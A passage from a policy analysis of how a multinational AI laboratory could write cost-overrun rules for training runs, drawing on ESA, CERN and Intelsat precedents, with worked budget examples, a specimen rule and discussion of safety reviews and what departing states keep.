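Whether that counts as an overrun depends on what the states have approved. If they approve each run separately, the second run has its own budget, and spending can multiply every year without breaching the limit. If they approve a constant annual budget, the laboratory exceeds the limit almost at once and stays over it, so the states learn nothing new from the review.

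They could instead approve several years of growth in advance. Suppose they expect spending to triple each year for five years, starting from 1 unit. They would then approve 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 units. If spending grows by 3.5× a year instead, the total is about 210 units, an overrun of 73%. The laboratory would be only 12.5% over its plan after two years and would pass 20% during the third. A small error in the growth rate therefore produces a large overrun, most of it in the last year.

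Governments are unlikely to agree to such a plan. The laboratory's planned spending in the fifth year would be 81 times that in the first, so a laboratory that began with a $1.39 billion run would ask for about $113 billion that year. Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue until 2030, but a joint laboratory would probably have to stop following them sooner.

OpenAI's forecasts show how quickly spending plans in AI can become outdated. In February 2026 it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. By July the forecast had risen 25% to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives a figure of $856 billion from a presentation to investors, which would be a 43% increase. Either increase exceeds 20% in about five months. Much of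 it is presumably escalation, since OpenAI wants more computing to compete. Under ESA's treaty, such an increase might still count toward the limit, because Annex III exempts only changes in the price level.

OpenAI's cash burn, the money it pays out beyond what it takes in, has also exceeded its forecast. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it will reach $45 billion in 2026, roughly 80% more than expected. According to *曝OpenAI开支超预期80%！投资人已“感到厌倦* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the February forecast was $25 billion, and OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. A council meeting in June with first-quarter accounts would have seen nothing wrong, because the spending accelerated in the second half of the year.

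The 80% figure also depends on what is counted. OpenAI now expects revenue of $35 billion, about 16% more than it had forecast. Revenue plus cash burn roughly equals total spending, which rises by 45%, from about $55 billion to $80 billion. The 45% increase would be more relevant to a state-funded laboratory with little income of its own.

### What the states would save by stopping

A collider takes a decade or more to build, and a half-built one can't do any physics. A training run lasts months and produces something usable along the way. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, so they can stop the run, use the chips for other work, and resume training later.

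Because a training run is short, the council could easily miss its chance to make a decision. The 145-day run in the example could begin a week after one council meeting and finish a month before the next. If it overran to 181 days, it would end at about the time of the next meeting, when the states would already owe the whole $1.74 billion.

On the other hand, the laboratory could detect the problem very early. A run at 32% utilisation instead of 40% completes only 80 cents' worth of planned operations for each dollar. Its cost performance index is therefore 0.80, the same as the telescope's. The telescope's managers needed a large number of finished dishes to be sure of that figure, but a computing cluster can measure its utilisation within days. (The index would measure how much training the laboratory had done, and the model could still turn out to be bad.)

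A checkpoint also changes the argument from remaining cost that kept ITER's members paying. The states should now continue only if:

value of finished model − value of checkpoint > money that stopping would save

Suppose the run is halfway through its 868 million chip-hours. The states have spent $0.87 billion and would have to spend another $0.87 billion to finish. The finished model would be worth $1.5 billion, but the checkpoint is already worth $0.8 billion. Finishing would add $0.7 billion of value, which is less than it would cost, so the states should stop. If a half-finished run were worthless, like half a collider, finishing would add the full $1.5 billion and they should continue.

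This assumes that stopping saves $0.87 billion, which depends on how the laboratory pays for its chips. If it rents them by the hour, it can stop paying, but if it has signed a long contract and has no other use for the chips, it saves little more than electricity. Energy made up 2–6% of the development cost of the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so the saving might be only $20–50 million. In that case, the states would do better to finish the run, even though it was well over its limit.

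Long contracts are common. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, much of which Anthropic must pay for regardless of how much customers use its models. A week later, an amended prospectus put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic has good reason to sign long contracts because it expects them to be cheaper than the capacity it now rents at short notice (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A joint laboratory would face the same choice between long contracts and short-notice rental, and the cheaper long contracts would make its overrun limit less useful.

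If the states buy the cluster, they can reuse it after abandoning a training run. Suppose they own a one-gigawatt data centre and abandon a run that has occupied the whole site for 90 days. Epoch AI puts the full annual cost of such a site at $8.5 billion, including depreciation, so the run would have cost about $2.1 billion, or 6% of the $38 billion purchase price. That figure would be $3.2 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $1.7 billion if it lasted seven. By contrast, CERN had spent 30% of the LHC's eventual cost by the end of 2001, largely on parts with no obvious use elsewhere.

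The remaining equipment loses value quickly, though. Each year's new chips do 49% more work per dollar than the previous year's, so a year-old chip should sell for about two-thirds of its original price, and a two-year-old one for less than half. The states would have recovered the money only by selling the cluster or using it for work they would otherwise have paid for.

A pause can cost more than an overrun. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an idle one-gigawatt site would cost more than $20 million a day, excluding electricity. A 60-day review, the length of the Pentagon's certification period, would cost about $1.3 billion. Waiting six months for the next council meeting would cost nearly $4 billion. The laboratory could avoid most of this loss by using the chips for other research during the review, but then the states would not save any money while they decided.

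A training run is a better candidate for stopping than a collider, but the decision whether to buy or reserve the chips matters more. With a new data centre, the states would have to make that decision about two years before a run could start, when they would know very little about what the run would cost.

### More capability for the same money

Spending is a poor guide to what an AI project is doing, because better chips and algorithms keep lowering the price of any given capability. This is a problem for an overrun limit, which relies on spending to track the project.

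The price of using a model of a given quality fell by more than ten times between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customer prices also depend on competition, so they don't measure training costs directly. More recently, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6× (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*), so each unit of computing was doing about 1.8 times as much useful work.

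Suppose a joint laboratory has a fixed budget of $1.39 billion for each yearly run. Better chips alone would raise the computing it could do in a run from 10^27 operations to about 2.2 × 10^27 after two years. If better algorithms also halved the computing needed for a given capability every year (an assumed rate, for illustration), the same budget would be equivalent to about three times as much computing after one year and nine times as much after two. The laboratory would report no overrun, but its third model could be far more capable than anything the states envisaged when they approved the first.

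This is the reverse of what happened with the telescope that stayed within budget by dropping 12 dishes. ESA adjusts its envelopes when prices rise, and the same logic would lower a computing envelope when chip prices fall. After a year, the laboratory would need only $0.93 billion for the original 10^27 operations. If it kept the full $1.39 billion, it would have expanded its scope by 49% without asking anyone. That might satisfy governments that cared only about their budgets, but it should not satisfy those that hoped a spending limit would also slow the development of dangerous capabilities.

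For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than that of GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI's spending on research computing was nevertheless projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A council that tracked only final training runs would have concluded that the project was shrinking, when both spending and capability were growing.

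Cheaper computing mostly hasn't reduced companies' spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage growing faster than computing costs fall, so total spending keeps rising. With a flat budget, a joint laboratory's computing would grow by 49% a year while the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, so it would fall behind by a factor of more than 3 after one year and about 11 after two. Its models would still improve, but if the governments had founded it to keep up with the leading companies, they would soon have to choose between a much larger budget and a less ambitious purpose.

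## How could a joint AI laboratory write its overrun rule?

Seven European countries launched a joint AI laboratory, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It has over €1 billion in initial funding and expects to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years and that the laboratory will also get public computing time.

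Public computing time is an in-kind contribution, so it can hide an overrun, as ITER's components do. If a training run takes 25% longer than planned on a public supercomputer, the laboratory may not need any extra cash, and its accounts will not show the overrun. The states would notice it only if they had put a price on each hour of computing time.

The EU already shares the cost of computing in other ways. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU, national governments and companies, buys and runs supercomputers. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), a report from the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's eight machines. The EU is also planning "gigafactories", much larger AI data centres. The European Commission (2025) first planned to finance four of them and called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI". By July 2026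 the EU was inviting bids for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The increase from four to seven in 17 months is an escalation in scope rather than a cost overrun, but governments still have to find the money.

### What the larger plans say about cost

EFAI's initial funding would pay for about one training run the size of the last section's example. Several groups have proposed something much bigger.

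Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, ask for €30–35 billion over three years. The figure comes from Juijn and colleagues, whose itemised estimate is €31.5 billion:

| Item | € billion |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | 6.5 |
| Connections between chips | 5 |
| Staff | 4.5 |
| Energy | 1.5 |
| Operations | 1 |

The list includes no contingency. If chips and their connections cost 25% more than expected, the total would be €36 billion, above the top of the range.

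Under this plan, a board of member governments would make major decisions by a supermajority, with votes partly weighted by each state's investment, and managers would report to the board every quarter. Petropoulos and colleagues expect costs to continue after the first three years, partly because AI chips last only about four years, and they want governments to make long-term commitments. But their chapters on governance and funding contain no overrun threshold.

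*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects faster cost growth, with the most expensive training run rising from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the most expensive computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The paper gives no total budget or overrun rule for its proposed partnership, but it says the partnership should make decisions quickly and avoid the "lengthy consensus processes" of some earlier international projects.

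Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States would hold 52%. The project would sell some of its equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the draft clearly allows for rising costs. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Cost increases aren't listed as major decisions, so the United States could apparently approve them alone. The draft doesn't specify whether the other members would then have to pay.

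Unsurprisingly, early proposals leave out an overrun rule. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, supports a "CERN for AI" but says that how it would make decisions still has to be specified (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). Still, governments will probably find it easier to agree on an overrun rule before they know which of them will want to use it.

### The cost limit in the Intelsat agreement

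Forethought modelled its draft on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. The original Intelsat agreement had a cost limit, which Forethought's draft leaves out.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) based members' contributions on an estimate of $200 million. If total contributions were going to exceed $300 million, 50% above the original estimate, the members had to hold a special conference before the governing committee could decide anything. The conference could only make recommendations, and it had no deadline.

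No member had to pay any part of an increase above $200 million. If one declined, the others could cover its share, and each member's ownership and votes would change to match. If a member with a 10% share paid $20 million of the first $200 million and nothing towards the next $100 million, its share would fall to about 6.7%. This is gentler than ESA's rule, because a reluctant state can stay in the project with less influence.

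Intelsat also had a way to break deadlocks. Important decisions needed the support of the largest member, the United States, plus other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. If the committee hadn't approved a budget category, contract or launch for the first satellites within 60 days, the 12.5% threshold dropped to 8.5%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that this stopped the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently, while the United States still needed some allied support. The lower threshold didn't apply to extra contributions, so members could use it to speed up spending of money already approved, but not to speed up requests for more.

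### A specimen rule

The rule below is an original example that appears in none of these plans. It borrows from CERN, ESA, Intelsat and American law, and its numbers are only a starting point for negotiation.

1. The states approve separate envelopes for facilities, for research and for each training run expected to cost more than $500 million. They also approve a total for five years.
2. The limit for each envelope, and for the five-year total, is 20% above the first figure the states approved. Rebaselining doesn't change it. Once costs pass the limit, each further increase of 10% of the original figure needs another vote.
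3. Each envelope includes a contingency. A finance committee of national delegates decides within a week whether to release it.
4. A cost office that answers to the council, and not to the director, reports every two weeks during a training run. If it expects an envelope to exceed its limit, it tells the council within three days.
5. The council then has 21 days to decide whether to pay more. Approval needs two-thirds of the states, which must also supply two-thirds of the money. The run continues in the meantime.
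6. If the council doesn't approve the increase in time, the laboratory saves a checkpoint and pauses the run. Other approved research can use the chips. States that want to finish the run may pay the extra cost themselves, and their share of the votes rises.
7. Once costs pass the limit, any state may leave after paying its share of the contracts already authorised.

Separate envelopes are necessary because almost any overrun on a single run would go unnoticed in one large research budget. They also make it obvious that the decision to fund data centres and their equipment deserves the most attention. In Juijn and colleagues' budget, these account for almost four-fifths of the money, and the states would have to commit most of it before the first large run began.

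The boundaries between envelopes will cause arguments. If the laboratory owns its chips, the cost office should charge each run a fixed price per chip-hour, which the states set when they approve the run. Otherwise a fall in market prices could hide bad engineering. The five-year total should include the purchase of the chips but not these internal charges, to avoid counting the same money twice. The finance committee should have to consent before costs are moved between envelopes.

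The five-year total is meant to catch escalation. A laboratory that planned one leading run a year from 2026 to 2028 would need about $10.5 billion at the costs that Abecassis and colleagues project. If costs grew from the same starting point at Epoch AI's latest estimate of 3.5× a year, it would need $19.3 billion, 83% more, even if every run stayed within its own envelope.

The contingency procedure follows the one CERN used after 2002, but CERN's management asked for money once a year, which would be too infrequent for a run that lasts six months. Quarterly reports would also be too slow, since the council might get only one or two before the run ended. Petropoulos and colleagues already propose an independent board whose audits management could not influence, and that board could oversee a cost office.

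### A $2 billion run that will cost $2.5 billion

Suppose ten states, each paying a tenth, approve an envelope of $2 billion for one training run. The baseline is $1.7 billion, which covers 170 days of training at $10 million a day, the price of renting about 208,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The other $300 million is contingency. The laboratory has rented the chips for 200 days, so it owes the full $2 billion whatever happens.

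The limit is $2.4 billion, 41% above the baseline. Most of the ordinary problems in the last section's examples would stay below it.

On day 125, engineers find that faulty data has been damaging the model for 80 days. They have to go back to the checkpoint from day 45 and do the remaining 125 days of training from there. The run has cost $1.25 billion so far and will now cost $2.5 billion in total, an overrun of 25%. Frequent cost reports would not have helped, because the chips were working perfectly and nobody knew about the fault.

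The council has until day 146 to decide whether to finish the run. Stopping for good at that point would save about $770 million. The states would avoid $500 million in new rental, and other research could use half of the chips for the rest of the contract, which is worth $270 million. The states should finish the run if that would add at least $770 million to the value of the checkpoint.

The table shows what would happen under different defaults if they disagree, assuming the laboratory can rent more chips at the same price when it needs them.

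| Outcome after day 146 | Cost of the run ($ billion) | Finished on | Cost to a state that opposed the increase ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run continues by default | 2.50 | day 250 | 250 |
| The run pauses, and the states agree to resume 60 days later | 2.77 | day 310 | 277 |
| The run pauses and never resumes | 1.73 | never | 173 |
| Three states stay but don't pay the increase | 2.50 | day 250 | 200 |
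| Three states leave | 2.50 | day 250 | 200 |

Continuing by default is the cheapest way to finish the model, and it suits a laboratory that expects its states to be slow to decide. But it reduces the limit to little more than a requirement to give notice. If stopping needed the two-thirds majority, four states that wanted the run could make the other six keep paying for it. Managers would also have no reason to help the council reach a decision.

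Pausing by default would instead let any four states block a run that six wanted. They might do so to get something unrelated, such as a data centre, and the threat would be serious because a 60-day pause would add $270 million to the cost.

Letting willing states pay the increase removes most of that power. If six states wanted to finish the run, they could split the $500 million and pay $83 million each instead of $50 million. The main reason for making a pause the default is that a minority can refuse to pay without stopping the others.

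This rule does tempt states to let others pay, as FAIR's smaller partners could with Germany. A state that expects the training run to continue anyway can save $50 million by voting no. Losing votes may do little to deter it, so it should probably also have to pay an outsider's price to use the finished model.

The laboratory has already signed contracts for the whole envelope, so a state that leaves pays as much as one that stays and refuses, and few would have a reason to leave. If the laboratory had rented its chips by the day, a state that left on day 125 would owe only $125 million, and three departures would raise the cost to each of the other seven from $250 million to $304 million. Flexible contracts make it easier to stop a run, but they also let states leave their partners with more of the cost.

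A pause is a worse default if no other research can use the chips, since it would then waste $10 million a day. The laboratory could instead continue until day 200, when it would have spent the $2 billion the states had approved, and stop unless they had voted for more. The disadvantage is that finishing would then cost only $500 million more, so the states would almost certainly pay it.

### Should a cost overrun also trigger a safety review?

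Governments that build an AI laboratory together will want to know when its models might be becoming dangerous. Using the overrun limit for this too has some appeal, because spending is easy to measure and the council will already have a report. Larger training runs may also produce capabilities that nobody predicted, so a run that grows well beyond its plan could deserve further review.

Four possible runs show how well this would work:

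| What happens | Passes the cost limit? | Needs a new safety review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers repeat 80 days of training because of bad data | Yes | Probably not |
| Researchers train for 50% longer because the model keeps improving | Yes | Yes |
| Cheaper chips allow 49% more training within the same budget | No | Yes |
| $50 million of extra training teaches an existing model advanced biology | No | Yes |

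A cost trigger works correctly only in the second case. It raises a false alarm in the first, because the finished model will have had no more useful training than the states approved. It misses the other two, and the last is the most worrying because the laboratory can repeat a cheap run often and the council might never hear about it.

The published plans use better measures. Forethought's draft requires approval for any run above 10^27 operations, and lets the project change that threshold as algorithms improve. This rule would catch the third case if the approved run was near the threshold, but not the fourth. Petropoulos and colleagues want safety measures to depend on what a model can do, so that a certain level of ability in synthetic biology, for example, might require extra monitoring. Such tests could catch all three dangerous cases, but only if somebody thinks of the right ones.

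Linking the two reviews could also do harm. A manager who expects a cost report to bring in safety inspectors has one more reason to delay it. The opposite problem, in which a safety investigation raises costs, may be worse. If the laboratory in the example paused its run for 40 days to investigate something alarming, the pause would cost up to $400 million and could push a run that had already used its contingency to the limit. Engineers should not have to choose between investigating a danger and staying within budget.

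The states could pay for safety pauses from a separate budget and leave that cost out of the overrun, as ESA does with inflation. Managers would be tempted to describe ordinary delays as safety pauses, so the cost office would need to check each claim.

A cost overrun can still be a reason to check whether the extra money is buying more training than the states approved. If it is, the safety staff should look at the run again. Otherwise the overrun is only a financial problem, and the laboratory should keep testing its models on the usual schedule.

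### Is reapproval too slow?

Many supporters of a joint laboratory would dislike this rule because they think governments are already moving too slowly. The American think tank Brookings argues that long development times make delay "especially dangerous" for countries other than the United States and China. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that countries that want to control their own AI must compete at the frontier, and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre". On this view, a laboratory that stops to consult ten finance ministries can no longer compete.

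How much this matters depends on what the laboratory is for. Juijn and colleagues say Europe should pursue neglected research into trustworthy AI rather than try to beat American companies at their current approach. Losing three weeks would damage that project much less than the one Leicht has in mind.

The run continues during the 21 days, so the rule delays it only if the states fail to agree. States that can't agree on a 25% overrun would presumably have trouble making other decisions too.

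The states could go faster by approving several stages in advance. They could agree that the next run will start automatically if the last one stayed within its limit, its model passed the safety tests and the new price is no more than 2.4 times the old one. But if the first run cost $2 billion, the second could cost $4.8 billion and the third $11.5 billion. Governments would be promising up to $18.3 billion, most of it for a third run that nobody had designed yet. They may be willing to approve the second run in advance but should keep a vote on the third.

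The council could also let a small committee of states add 10% to an envelope in an emergency. In the example, that would be $200 million, enough to keep the run going for another 20 days while the council decided what to do. The committee should be able to do this only once per run, and the money should count towards the limit. Otherwise the emergency increase will soon become part of the normal budget.

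Short deadlines are the simplest answer, but ministers can't always meet them. Even Intelsat's 60 days would be more than a third of the planned run. Parliaments are even slower, so each government would have to get its parliament's permission in advance. In the example, a parliament might authorise $200 million for the approved envelope and another $100 million that the government could spend only after a council vote.

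Managers who know that the parliaments have authorised $3 billion may stop treating $2 billion as the limit. The reserve would still be worth having, because the 21-day deadline would have little effect without it.

The need for speed is a better argument against applying the same procedure to every decision. The council needs to think hard about buying a data centre, and has time to because the building will take about two years, but it doesn't need to meet when a run is 8% over budget.

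### What a departing state takes with it

ESA's practice of letting a departing state keep its existing rights works well enough for satellites, because a right to use the data doesn't give the state control of the satellite. But a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a departing state that kept a copy could run the model, change it or pass it on. The remaining members couldn't get the copy back.

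A departing state should therefore not receive the weights. It could instead keep access, at the members' price and for perhaps two years, to the models the laboratory finished while the state was a member. It would have no special right to the model from the run it refused to finish. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a class of partial members who can use less sensitive models over the internet but have no vote. This might suit a state that wanted to stop paying for large runs without breaking off relations.

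Forethought's draft would provide some technical protection by encrypting the weights and giving each founding member part of the key. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could use the full model, so a state that left could not use it with its own part of the key alone.

Departures might also make it hard for the remaining members to use the model. The laboratory has nine founding members and needs six of their nine key parts to unlock the weights. If three states left and kept their parts, any one of the remaining six could block access. If four left with theirs, the remaining five could not unlock the weights on their own. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to encrypt the weights again and issue new parts before a departure took effect.

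Hardware is harder to protect because it sits in one country's territory. Forethought would put half of the computing in the United States and give the leaders of every founding member an off switch for it. The switch would prevent a host government from using the machines after a dispute, but the other members wouldn't get their money back.

The founding agreement could require a departing host either to let the laboratory keep using the data centre or to buy the other members' shares at current value. At the recent rate of chip improvement, a cluster that cost $10 billion would be worth about $4.5 billion after two years, so a host with a 10% share would owe the others roughly $4 billion.

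A state that leaves will also keep what its researchers have learned. Abecassis and colleagues point out that AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so much of a laboratory's advantage is what its employees know. Confidentiality agreements might slow the loss, but a government that left after a few years could still hire people who knew how to train the next model.
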